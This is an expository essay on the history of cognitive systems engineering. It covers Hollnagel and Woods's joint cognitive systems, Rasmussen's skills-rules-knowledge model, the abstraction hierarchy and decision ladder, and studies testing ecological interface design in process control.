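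On a web page last updated in 2007, Hollnagel defined a cognitive system more plainly as one that can control what it does. He included people, higher animals, organisations and certain kinds of machines. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. By this definition joint cognitive systems are everywhere, and a gardener with a spade may well be one. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a particular person and machine belong together. An analyst can consider them together, but then has to find out whether doing so explains anything.

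The change was more gradual than the two definitions suggest. Hollnagel and Lind had summarised cognitive systems engineering without mentioning symbols in a 1982 paper about control. In 1984 Hollnagel called for a "cybernetic" model of decision making, showing how a system steers itself towards its goal. He thought that existing models, including Rasmussen's, broke decisions into separate steps and left out how people control them. The 2005 book largely brought the definition into line with what Hollnagel had been writing for more than twenty years.

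The ideas about machines changed more. Bade reports that in 2005 Hollnagel and Woods spoke of "co-agency", in which a person and a machine act together on the process, where others spoke of interaction. They also distinguished two ways of using a tool, drawing on the philosopher Don Ihde, whom Hollnagel and Lind had cited in 1982. A tool can amplify what operators can do, or interpret the process for them. Operators who rely on an interpreter may come to know the display instead of the plant, so Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to aim for amplifiers.

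By 2005 Hollnagel and Woods had also become sceptical of machines that adapt to their users. In 1982 Hollnagel and Lind had thought such machines necessary for controlling very complex processes. Hollnagel and Woods now argued that artefacts were poor models of people and would probably stay so for the foreseeable future. They expected adaptive interfaces to succeed only in narrow kinds of work that designers understood well.

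### How new was it?

Wilson and colleagues do not accept that cognitive engineering was new. They argue that academic psychology itself began as cognitive engineering. Nineteenth-century astronomers had to time when a star crossed a mark in the telescope, and different observers recorded different times. The difference, called the personal equation, was large enough to affect calculations for navigation. George Airy, at the Greenwich observatory, measured it by having astronomers time an artificial star. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of academic psychology, studied the same problem in the laboratory. He published data only from people who had made at least 10,000 reactions, so that their skill would match that of working astronomers.

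Psychologists and astronomers were therefore studying skilled people at their instruments, and even using a simulator, more than a century before Three Mile Island. But the example fits the idea of a joint cognitive system badly, because measuring a person's error and correcting for it treats the person as a component. Ormsby Mitchel, an American astronomer who did similar work, called the observer "an imperfect and variable machine". Hollnagel and Woods wanted to leave this approach behind.

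The case for continuity is stronger nearer to 1983. In his 1951 list, Fitts had credited people with judgement and improvisation, so human factors researchers had not overlooked thinking. In 1974, Rasmussen, at Risø, had called for designers to plan the operator's and the instruments' data processing as one system. Hollnagel and Woods named and defined this idea, and made it the basis of a field.

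Wilson and colleagues also object to the field's methods. They distinguish micro-cognition (single capacities such as working memory) from macro-cognition (the thinking that skilled people do at work with their tools and colleagues). Researchers in cognitive systems engineering mostly observe macro-cognition in the field, while cognitive psychologists mostly run experiments on micro-cognition. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to run experiments on macro-cognition and observe micro-cognition in the field as well. They accept that context matters, since people who normally use a calculator or written reminders will behave differently without them, but an observer in the field cannot hold everything else constant. They also mention a worry that the field is moving towards "haphazard tinkering", though they think it may be unwarranted, and note that its advocates often struggle to quantify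 what they have achieved.

The charge of tinkering seems too harsh. According to the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, practitioners use some of the same methods as ethnographers but apply them to specific issues, often for a limited time, so that designers can use the results directly.

Wilson and colleagues give figures for only one of the successes they describe. Researchers observed American soldiers who were expert at finding landmines, analysed the knowledge and skills they used, and designed new training around the results. Detection rates rose from 5 to 95 per cent. This is strong evidence for studying experts at work, but weaker evidence for the 1983 paper's ideas, because the researchers analysed how individual experts process information, which a cognitive psychologist could also have done. Wilson and colleagues also attribute the failure of a $170 million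 FBI computer system to the lack of such work. The agency had left the software developers to define how its agents operated, but an ordinary study of what the agents needed might also have prevented the failure.

Defenders of the break reply that studying the parts more carefully will not answer their question. Flach compares a work system to a sports team, which is more than a collection of people. He thinks designers who allow for the "human factor" still treat the person as a component, most often the one that causes errors. Hollnagel wrote in 2007 that cognitive systems engineering differs from the study of human-machine interaction in its approach, not in what it studies. He is still uneasy with the older discipline's name, which Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) put in quotation marks in their title, *The ironies of ‘human factors’*.

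The clicking rod counters that observers noticed in a simulator after Three Mile Island give this reply some support. Nobody would have found that signal by testing an operator's hearing or reading the counters' specification. But a researcher could also have silenced the counters in the simulator and measured how much later the crew reacted. Treating people and machines as one system does not rule out experiments, and Wilson and colleagues are probably right that the field needs more of them. Hollnagel and Woods did change what researchers took as their unit of study, but their ideas were older than the subtitle "New wine in new bottles" suggests.

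Researchers now apply the idea of a joint cognitive system to people who work with AI. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) draws on it, among other views, for emergencies such as wildfires and the COVID-19 pandemic, in which many teams work through many tools and networked machines. Most models of people and automation still assume one person and one machine. People disagree about whether to call an AI system in such a team a cognitive agent. The 1983 definition allows it, and AI systems that plan a task and revise the plan as they go come much closer to that definition than any control-room machine did in 1983. The 2005 forecast that artefacts would remain poor models of their users looks less certain now that people hold long conversations with them. Someone who doubts that a machine can have goals of its own can still use the framework. Hollnagel's later definition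 requires only one part of a joint cognitive system to be cognitive, and the people in the team meet that condition.

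## Rasmussen's 1986 book and its models of human work

While Hollnagel and Woods were arguing that designers should treat operator and machine as one unit, Jens Rasmussen at Risø was working out what designers should put on the screen. His short book *Information processing and human-machine interaction* (1986) brought together models he had developed in papers over about ten years. Its subtitle, *An approach to cognitive engineering*, uses Norman's term.

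In the preface, which Flach quotes in a blog post, Rasmussen recalled that his group had struggled to connect control engineering with psychology after its accident analyses. He wrote that "the traditional human factors field had very little to offer" because, like experimental psychology, it accepted only objective data about overt activity. An operator who stands at a panel for three minutes working out what has gone wrong produces almost no such data.

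### When a computer makes things worse

By 1980 computers could process a plant's measurements before displaying them, and engineers hoped that this would spare operators from hundreds of simultaneous alarms. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, asked what made the operators' job complex. They argued that complexity belongs to a particular description of a plant rather than to the plant itself, just as a simple object becomes complex under a microscope. A control room with one indicator per sensor gives operators only one description, which must be detailed enough for any situation. A computer can also provide coarser descriptions, so that operators see only as much detail as they need.

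This help can make the operator's work harder if a display does not match the operator's strategy and understanding of the process. The operator then has to work out what the computer has done with the data as well as what the plant is doing. For example, if a computer compares the alarms with stored patterns and names the most likely fault, an operator who is trying to trace where the water is going can't easily check that answer. Rasmussen and Lind rejected such stored patterns as a basis for diagnosis, partly because the number of possible patterns is practically infinite.

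Rasmussen had a model for each of the three things a designer needs to know to make the display fit: how people use information, how the plant's parts serve its purposes, and which decisions somebody has to make.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

The division into skills, rules and knowledge (SRK) refines the fast and slow processors of Rasmussen's 1974 report. Skill-based behaviour, such as handwriting or riding a bicycle, runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. The person uses information as *signals*, continuous quantities that guide movement and have no further meaning. An operator who turns a knob to keep a pointer on its mark uses the gap between the pointer and the mark as a signal.

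The typical errors are the slips that Rasmussen described in 1974. Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, remarked that a person may need only a single decision, to go home for dinner, to drive there. Following the same routine, the driver may go past a shop where he had meant to stop.

In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, learned from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. The person treats information as *signs*, which indicate an action by habit or convention but cannot be used to work out why the action works or to predict how the plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. The typical error is to apply a good rule in the wrong situation, because a sign that usually accompanies one condition has appeared with another. People may also keep looking for a rule when none exists. Rasmussen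 found an example in the testimony of Craig Faust, an operator at Three Mile Island, who told Congress that the crew were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by".

When no rule fits, a person has to reason from a mental model. Rasmussen called this knowledge-based behaviour. The person sets a goal, thinks of possible plans and tests them mentally or by trying them out. Here information consists of *symbols*, which stand for properties in the model and can support new conclusions. The model may be wrong, and even with a good one people can hold only a few parts of a problem in mind at once. They prefer a sequence of simple steps and tend not to go back and try another line of reasoning.

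Rasmussen acknowledged that Fitts had made a similar division. Fitts held that people learning a skill pass through a cognitive, then an associative, then an autonomous phase. Since Fitts was a leading figure in classical human factors, that field had more to offer than the 1986 preface suggests. Rasmussen added the idea that the levels work together in one experienced person, who within a minute may steer by skill, choose the next task by rule and puzzle over an odd reading.

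### The abstraction hierarchy

Rasmussen recorded people repairing computers and running process plants, and found that they switched between quite different descriptions of the same equipment. He arranged these descriptions in five levels.

| Level | What it describes | Example from a power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Supplying electricity to the grid within safety limits |
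| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass, energy and information | Energy from the fuel divides between the grid and the cooling tower |
| Generalised function | Standard processes, whatever equipment performs them | Heat transfer, or control of a water level |
| Physical function | How particular equipment works | An electric motor drives the feedwater pump |
| Physical form | Shape, material and location | The size of a valve and its place in the building |

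Someone who moves up a level in this hierarchy drops physical detail but gains a principle that explains how the parts work together. An engineer could know every pump and pipe without knowing that together they carry heat to the turbine. Moving through the hierarchy is therefore different from dividing the plant into smaller and smaller parts, although people who think about a plant more abstractly usually also consider more of it at once.

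Each level of the hierarchy gets its purpose from the level above. The plant has to supply energy, so heat has to reach the turbine, which requires feedwater to flow and the pump to run. Nothing in the pump itself determines how fast it should turn. The causes of a failure, however, come from lower levels. If a bearing seizes, the pump stops, the feedwater stops, and the steam system can no longer carry energy to the turbine. Rasmussen and Lind took this distinction from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. An analyst needs to know both purposes and causes to recognise a fault, because a valve that passes water is faulty only if it is supposed to be shut.

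An operator does not have to keep all five levels in mind, because for any process the level above gives the reason for it and the level below shows how the plant carries it out. Rasmussen and Lind wanted displays linked in the same way. In a disturbance, the operator would work down from the top and look for the broken part last, as in the group's 1974 sequence. But because disturbances begin at the bottom, the computer would still have to monitor the low-level measurements and give early warning.

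### The decision ladder

The decision ladder maps the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. A person first becomes alert to the need to act, then observes the available data and identifies the state of the plant. Next, the person evaluates what that state means for safety and production, and chooses a target state. The person then defines a task that will bring the plant to that target, plans a procedure and carries it out. Rasmussen drew the steps of analysis going up one side of the ladder and the steps of planning going down the other, with the judgement about goals at the top.

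Each step ends in what Rasmussen and Lind called a "state of knowledge", a result that a person can put into words, such as "the feedwater flow is low". They thought this was efficient because people can assemble a decision from standard routines and reuse answers from earlier occasions.

Experienced people often cross from one side to the other without going over the top. An alarm may prompt an immediate action, or readings may suggest a procedure before the operator has identified the plant's state. An operator may also recognise the state and start the usual task without reconsidering the goal. These shortcuts are a large part of an operator's skill, but they can lead the operator into what Rasmussen and Lind called "traps" when the situation is less familiar than it looks.

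The operator does not have to take every step. A designer takes some in advance by installing an automatic shut-down, and a computer might identify the plant's state but let the operator choose the target.

### A valve that leaks

The following illustration puts the models together. It extends an example of a flowmeter that Rasmussen used to explain signals, signs and symbols.

A pipe drains hot water from a cooling loop. The panel shows the pipe's valve as shut, but the valve is leaking, and a flowmeter on the pipe reads slightly above zero. When the valve is open, the operator uses the meter's pointer as a signal for adjusting the flow. When the valve is shut, the reading serves as a sign, because the operator has learned that any value other than zero means the meter has drifted and needs recalibrating. On the ladder, the operator goes straight from an observation to a procedure, without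 identifying the state of the plant.

The habit is sensible, because until now the meter has always been at fault. Rasmussen and Lind called the use of convenient signs very efficient in general, but "disastrous when faults change the system's behaviour". The operators at Three Mile Island discounted the hot drain pipe in much the same way. The operator in the example breaks the habit only if the reading returns after recalibration and makes them think water may really be moving in the pipe. They are then using the reading as a symbol to reason about the plant.

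A display of the loop's mass balance could start that reasoning sooner. The amount of water in the loop should change by the inflow minus the outflow. If 50 kilograms enter each second and 50 leave by the routes the computer tracks, but the amount in the loop falls by 2 kilograms a second, then more than seven tonnes an hour are unaccounted for. An energy balance would give a partly separate check, because the escaping water carries heat. The computer would have to calculate the energy flows from other measurements, since no single instrument can read them.

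The gap appears at the level of abstract function. At higher levels, the operator can judge whether the loss threatens the cooling and whether to add water or shut down. At lower levels, the operator can ask which drain lines could lose that much water, then which valve is responsible, and eventually send somebody to find the dirt under its seat.

A faulty inlet meter would also produce a gap on the display, although the operator would at least have to explain it. The balance also depends on a good estimate of the water in the loop, so it would be wrong if the level gauge rose as the loop emptied, as the one at Three Mile Island did.

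### Evidence for the models and the displays

The ladder's neat steps make it look better supported by the field studies than it is. Rasmussen and Lind conceded in 1982 that the recordings revealed little about how operators reasoned, so the rational order of the steps came partly from the researchers.

The SRK levels were derived mainly from reports of human error, supplemented by what people had said. The reasoning was that someone well adapted to a job does what the job requires, so mental processes become visible only when they fail. This is a good reason to study errors, although an incident report seldom shows which level a person was using.

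Rasmussen's models do not predict times or error rates. He argued that a designer choosing a display mostly needs to know what kind of behaviour it will encourage. Such estimates were useful for refining details, and were easiest to obtain for skilled and routine work. He acknowledged that knowledge-based behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which his displays were chiefly meant to help, was the hardest to study by experiment.

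Rasmussen and Vicente (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, turned the models into principles for displays. They said a display should support all three levels of behaviour without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. They called the method ecological interface design, after the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who held that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. People can't perceive a plant's energy balance this way, and in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen treated this as the central problem for designers, whose job was to make such properties visible.

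Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, searched the literature and found no experiment comparing a display based on the abstraction hierarchy with any other type, so one of the main design ideas in Rasmussen's book was still untested five years later. Vicente ran the comparison on DURESS, a small simulation of two heated reservoirs. One display showed only physical variables, and the other added the functional levels. Novices and people with theoretical expertise in heat and fluid flow watched normal, faulty and random sequences of events, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the state of the system.

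The recall test relied on earlier findings that experts remember meaningful situations in their own field especially well. Vicente concluded that the results together fitted the idea that the fuller display better matched an expert's mental model and so supported problem solving better. But these experts knew the theory and were not working operators, and DURESS is tiny compared with a power plant.

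In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) noted that abnormal events cost the petrochemical industry billions of dollars a year. He tested ecological displays with professional operators in a full-scope simulator, and the results agreed with many of the earlier laboratory findings.

The most direct test of ecological displays in nuclear power came from Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. They tested six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor in Halden's simulator of that plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results come from six people, one in each crew. The operators used computer versions of the plant's old panels, an improved version with some extra graphics, and the ecological displays. The plant's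 procedures could resolve the fault in three of the six scenarios. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm separately from the response afterwards, giving up to three points for each action that experts had specified beforehand.

Lau and colleagues expected the ecological displays to do better overall, especially when procedures did not apply. They found a marked advantage only in monitoring for unanticipated events. For the other tasks, including dealing with unanticipated faults after the alarm, the displays made no difference. This supports part of Rasmussen's case, since a display of functions helped people notice problems nobody had planned for, but the evidence that it helps people solve them is weaker. In a companion paper on how well operators understood the situation, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues reported an advantage over traditional displays only when operators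 could not rely on procedures.

The displays also depend on their sensors, and a computer that combines many readings may combine their errors. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually added noise to the sensors in a later version of DURESS. People with the ecological display still reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. This largely answers the worry about speed, but a plant operator also has to keep the process stable.

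Other objections concern how people use the method. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) acknowledged that work in new fields, including some by its own authors, had led to usability concerns and misconceptions. A review by McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found that designers varied in how they used the method's founding ideas, including SRK. A successful display therefore does not necessarily confirm all of Rasmussen's models. Lau and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the nuclear industry had not widely adopted the method, partly because so few realistic tests had been done. The benefits they then found occur in rare events, which makes them hard to demonstrate to a utility.

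### Starting from the work or from the joint system

Rasmussen began with the structure of the work. He asked what a plant is for, which functions serve that purpose and what limits its equipment imposes, and only then which decisions remain and how people might make them. Hollnagel and Woods started from the behaviour of people and machines as a joint system, and asked how it keeps or loses control of a process. For the leaking valve, a designer following Rasmussen would work out that the display needs a mass balance, possibly before anyone had built the plant. An analyst following Hollnagel and Woods would ask how the crew came to believe from their instruments that the valve was shut, and what eventually changed their minds.

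Rasmussen's starting point works best where physical laws determine much of a system's structure. In a power plant, for example, water is conserved even when equipment fails. Hospitals and libraries have no comparable laws, and Rasmussen and his colleagues later widened their description of work to include how people divide up activities, organise themselves and manage one another. Hollnagel and Woods's starting point doesn't depend on such laws, but a designer using it can describe less of the system before there is behaviour to observe.

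The approaches overlapped, and Morten Lind worked on both. Hollnagel and Lind defined the control problem in terms that apply whether a person, a computer or both make the decisions. Rasmussen and Lind's ladder also doesn't specify who or what makes them. Flach, who admires Rasmussen's work, regards the whole field as an evolution of human factors rather than a revolution. He thinks the older concern with people's limited capacity for information was correct but insufficient, because design should also use their ability to improvise and make sense of surprises.

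In 1994 Rasmussen, Annelise Mark Pejtersen and L. P. Goodstein titled their book *Cognitive systems engineering*, so Hollnagel and Woods's term now also covered Rasmussen's approach. Flach, who had taught from drafts of the book at the University of Illinois, wrote more than 25 years after its publication that many designers of complex systems still had little idea what the field was and might ask how it differed from human factors.
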